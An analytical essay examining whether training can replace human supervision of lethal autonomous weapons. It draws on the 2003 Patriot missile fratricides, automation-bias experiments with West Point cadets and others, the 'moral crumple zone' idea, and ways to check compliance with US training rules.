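On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. In July the update was still pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

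The memorandum directs agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and an official might count a training check as one. But it also requires a curriculum on how to use AI systems and on AI's capabilities and limitations, so some training requirement will probably survive. A general course might teach operators the arithmetic of false alarms, but it would not tell them the false-alarm rate of their own weapon.

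### Can training replace live supervision?

Supporters of the American approach regard testing, training and doctrine as ways of exercising judgement before launch. The approach is appealing where the enemy jams communications, which is one of the main settings in which armies want LAWS. Nobody can supervise the weapon there, so armies must either rely on preparation or not use it. The US government adds that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties, so not using a LAWS might also lead to deaths.

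Just Security reports that some weapons that armies field could operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Whether a human chooses the target then depends on the crew following its training. Training can be a form of control in such cases, though a fragile one, because a crew under fire may be tempted to let the weapon choose.

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots agree that users must understand their weapons, but they don't think this is enough. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations, including against soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Even a commander who fully understands a weapon may not know that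 a soldier will surrender 20 minutes after launch.

This objection seems right when the target is a person, or a vehicle whose use can change quickly. It is much weaker when the target is a warship on the open sea, which will still be a warship when the weapon arrives. Training can replace supervision only to the extent that the facts the commander relied on stay the same until the strike.

A defender of the American approach could accept all this but reply that a well-trained commander would not use the weapon where the facts change too fast. The disagreement is then mostly about who should decide when the weapon may not be used. A treaty that bans a class of targets also rules out the occasional attack that would have been lawful and safe. Leaving the decision to commanders allows those attacks, but it relies on people under pressure to refuse a weapon that might save their own troops.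 Experiments on automation bias and the record of the Patriot missile system offer evidence on whether training makes people more willing to doubt a machine.

### Does training shift the blame?

Training could also make it easier to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Like the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the operator in Elish's account protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes even though the information they had in the control room was misleading.

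A supervising operator of a LAWS could easily end up in this position. Suppose the weapon gives its operator four seconds to cancel an attack and displays only a coloured symbol. After a wrong strike, the army can show that the operator passed a course on exactly this kind of error, but four seconds may have been too short for anyone to use what the course taught. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) makes the related point that meaningful accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control.

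The usual reply is that certifying an operator does not relieve commanders of responsibility. A commander who orders an attack is responsible for that decision, including the precautions. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are also responsible for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

The reply works well when a commander knowingly deploys an unreliable weapon. It works less well when a weapon malfunctions unexpectedly, because command responsibility normally requires a crime by a subordinate, and there may not have been one. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a commander approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one and an attack breaks the law, it is unclear whether the commander who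 approved the original target is responsible.

A well-drafted training rule could reduce the problem by placing duties on the people who field the weapon. Directive 3000.09 partly does this by requiring the military departments to certify the training and, for some weapons, senior officials to verify that the training works with the interface. In the four-second case, an investigator could then ask who certified that an operator could make a judgement in that time.

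## Does training make operators understand and question an autonomous weapon?

Training can teach operators to trust a weapon as easily as to question it. The US Army trained its Patriot air-defence crews mainly to trust the system, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Experiments suggest that better training helps people catch a machine's mistakes, but mostly the kinds they have practised catching.

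### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*), which makes it much like a supervised LAWS. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s and later helped the Army review the shootdowns.

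The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed without its crew knowing. As the aircraft descended, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The screen showed such a missile coming straight at the battery, and the Patriot crew fired.

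The Ministry of Defence describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. But Patriot crews learnt to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training focused on generic threats rather than on those in Iraq or on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the jet changed course. US investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

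*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the Army that the Patriot misclassified what it tracked, but that this information never reached operator training or the crews' written procedures. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills" and considered the Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

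After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley's 2017 account, a tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

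The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Training in how the modes and launcher settings interact might well have saved the pilot. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Training might not have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and training was only part of one of them. The battery also had no direct link to its headquarters and lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, so even a sceptical crew might have fired.

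The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also found that operators had learnt to trust the software. It considered this trust suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged, an extreme case of the earlier motorway example.

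Trusting the system was also useful. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. A crew that had learnt only to hesitate might have let some through. Operators need to learn when to doubt the system, which is presumably harder to teach than either trust or suspicion.

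### What the Army changed

The Army accepted after 2003 that the Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like the two shootdowns into its training, and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley adds in *Controlling armed robots*, a letter to Armed Forces Journal, that the Army was slowly backing away from the fully automatic mode.

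But the courses did not get much longer, and in 2017 Hawley still thought they were too short for such a complex job. Operators also moved to other posts before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews kept making the same kinds of errors, particularly when events did not follow the script.

Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he has some stake in being proved right, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised what crews had learnt. The Patriot's record is good evidence that poor training leaves crews unable to question a weapon, but much weaker evidence that good training would enable them to, because by Hawley's account the Army never fully tried such training.

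The training clauses in the Geneva drafts do not mention joint practice with other forces, and a more recent case suggests that this is a gap. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both crew members survived. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy's investigation found that one cause was a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of its carrier group. TWZ's summary does not blame automation, but a LAWS crew could also know its own weapon thoroughly and still have too little practice with the aircraft and headquarters around it.

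### What experiments have found

The best evidence on future officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

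In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets gave a wrong answer by following the algorithm in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, the study estimates that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age, trust in AI and practice scores.

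The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well developed the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when told that it had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when told that its testing and training were still under way. The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers. The cadets' result is encouraging because a commander deciding whether to launch a LAWS has to make much the same distinction.

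The researchers did not assign training at random, and West Point selects its students. The cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds. The public scored 52%, hardly better than guessing, so they had less reason to trust their own judgment. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for some of this, but not for differences in motivation or three years of public experience with chatbots. The study suggests that something about cadets protects them, but it may not be their training.

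Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, about as often as the public (45%). These figures are probably inflated, because they appear to include every easy round with an algorithm, even those in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. The number of trials analysed almost exactly matches the number expected if all those rounds were included.

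Operators who distrust a system too much can cause deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier study in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task. People with the least background in AI switched answers after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. A short general course on AI might therefore make wary operators overconfident.

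The study did not test training, since nobody in it took a course. A switch was not always a mistake, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, so the results at the top of the scale rest on few people. Still, the study is another reason not to rely on a general AI curriculum like the one the White House ordered.

Laboratory studies that trained people have distinguished the error of following an aid's wrong advice from that of overlooking a problem because the aid failed to report it. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that teaching people about automation bias reduced the first error but not the second. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone, which weakens the case for armies adding a second operator to solve the problem.

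In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the alarm missed, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced the misses later overlooked fewer faults, but they were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. With so few participants, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest improvement in rejecting wrong diagnoses.

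In another experiment at the same Berlin university, practice with an aid that failed made people check its advice more thoroughly, though not always enough. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey likewise found, in *Misuse of automation*, that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes did. Operators probably need to practise handling each kind of failure that matters. For the radar-hunting munition, those failures would include wrongly selecting a weather radar as a target and having a fault that its status display doesn't report.

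*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated. Training can make particular errors rarer, but a rule that relied on training to eliminate those errors would fail.

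A supervised LAWS is also harder to correct than the aids in most of these studies. At West Point, the algorithm's mistake had no effect unless the cadet changed an answer, but a supervised LAWS acts on its mistake unless the operator steps in. A tired or uncertain operator who does nothing therefore lets the attack go ahead. Kahn and colleagues could not test failures to act, so the cadets' good results may not carry over to supervised LAWS.

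### Updates, fading skills and seconds to decide

Trainers cannot teach a limitation that nobody has found, and they may also fall behind a weapon's updates. Over 25 years, upgrades to the Patriot changed its operators' job from controlling each engagement to supervising a largely automatic process, and Hawley found that their training had not kept up.

Retraining operators after significant updates helps only if somebody acts on the test results. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, its evaluators concluded that the software required more of operators than the training standard did. According to Hawley, the request to release it barely addressed the problem.

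The Defense Science Board recommended training with "unbriefed surprises" to prepare crews for failures that nobody has found yet. Such exercises can get a crew used to checking the system against other information, though they cannot show what the next failure will look like. If tests leave a weapon's behaviour too uncertain for such checks to help, training will not solve the problem, and a commander could hardly anticipate the weapon's effects as the Geneva draft requires.

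Skills also fade, and automation gives operators less hands-on practice to maintain them. In wartime, an army short of crews may cut its courses. Training can also be cut in peacetime. According to Hawley, the US Army reduced both the training and the experience of its Patriot crews after the system's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

An army can require operators to requalify regularly and practise in simulators. Hawley is fairly sceptical of simulators, because it is difficult to train people for the extreme situations in which a human most needs to intervene. Requalification helps only if the test is hard. Before 2003, Patriot crews qualified by doing routine drills. When a full course is impossible, commanders could shorten it and also restrict the weapon's use, for example by letting a crew trained only for open desert use it only there. A commander who is losing a battle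 might ignore the restriction.

The most serious objection is that operators may have no time to use their training. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley's 2007 report. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training can help operators use that minute better, but it can't keep them fully alert for the rest of the day.

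Setting limits before launch helps because commanders can think them through without pressure. The British inquiry concluded that the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter, given the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might well have saved the Tornado without requiring more of the Patriot's operators.

But people also have to understand the limits. The standby order was sensible, but it failed because an officer lifted it without realising what would follow. Limits can also be too strict. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to ask. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learnt what harm the restriction might have done.

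Haste can matter even when people approve every target. Kahn and colleagues report that in the 2026 war against Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System to give commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) lists outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as reported causes. Maven's maker, Palantir, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Nobody has established that the strike involved a LAWS, so it is at most a reported case of over-reliance on AI-supported targeting.

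### Checking compliance

A Patriot battery would probably have passed a simple inspection in 2003, because its crew had completed the training and could carry out the drills. An inspector would have had to ask what earlier tests had shown about misclassification, and whether the crew had ever practised recognising it, to find the problem.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
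| Outline of the course | whether the weapon's limits are a subject | whether the course covers the failures that matter |
| Certification records | who passed, when, and on which software version | how hard the test was |
| Exercise with planted failures | whether crews catch mistakes | how they behave under fire |
| Accident inquiry | what a crew knew when it fired | accidents that nobody investigates |

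The Patriot case also shows that attendance records are weak evidence of operators' competence. Hawley observed that before the 2006 software test, the unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews missed their performance objectives.

Training certificates would be more useful if they listed the software version, because an inspector could see whose training was out of date. Outsiders would learn more from watching an exercise. A state could invite them to one that uses invented faults, which would keep the weapon's real weaknesses secret. The observers should count both the false targets the crew rejects and the real ones it engages, since otherwise a crew that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

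Outsiders would still not see a weapon's true error rates, the mode a crew selects in combat, or whether its commanders punish hesitation. Accident inquiries sometimes reveal these things, but the inquiries come late, and allies learn more from them than other outsiders do. The British investigators had access to American witness statements about the Tornado, while the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. The US military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18, according to a 2004 Washington Post article that the AI Incident Database reprints. If the victims are civilians in enemy territory, the people who trained the operators may be the only ones able to investigate what the operators knew.
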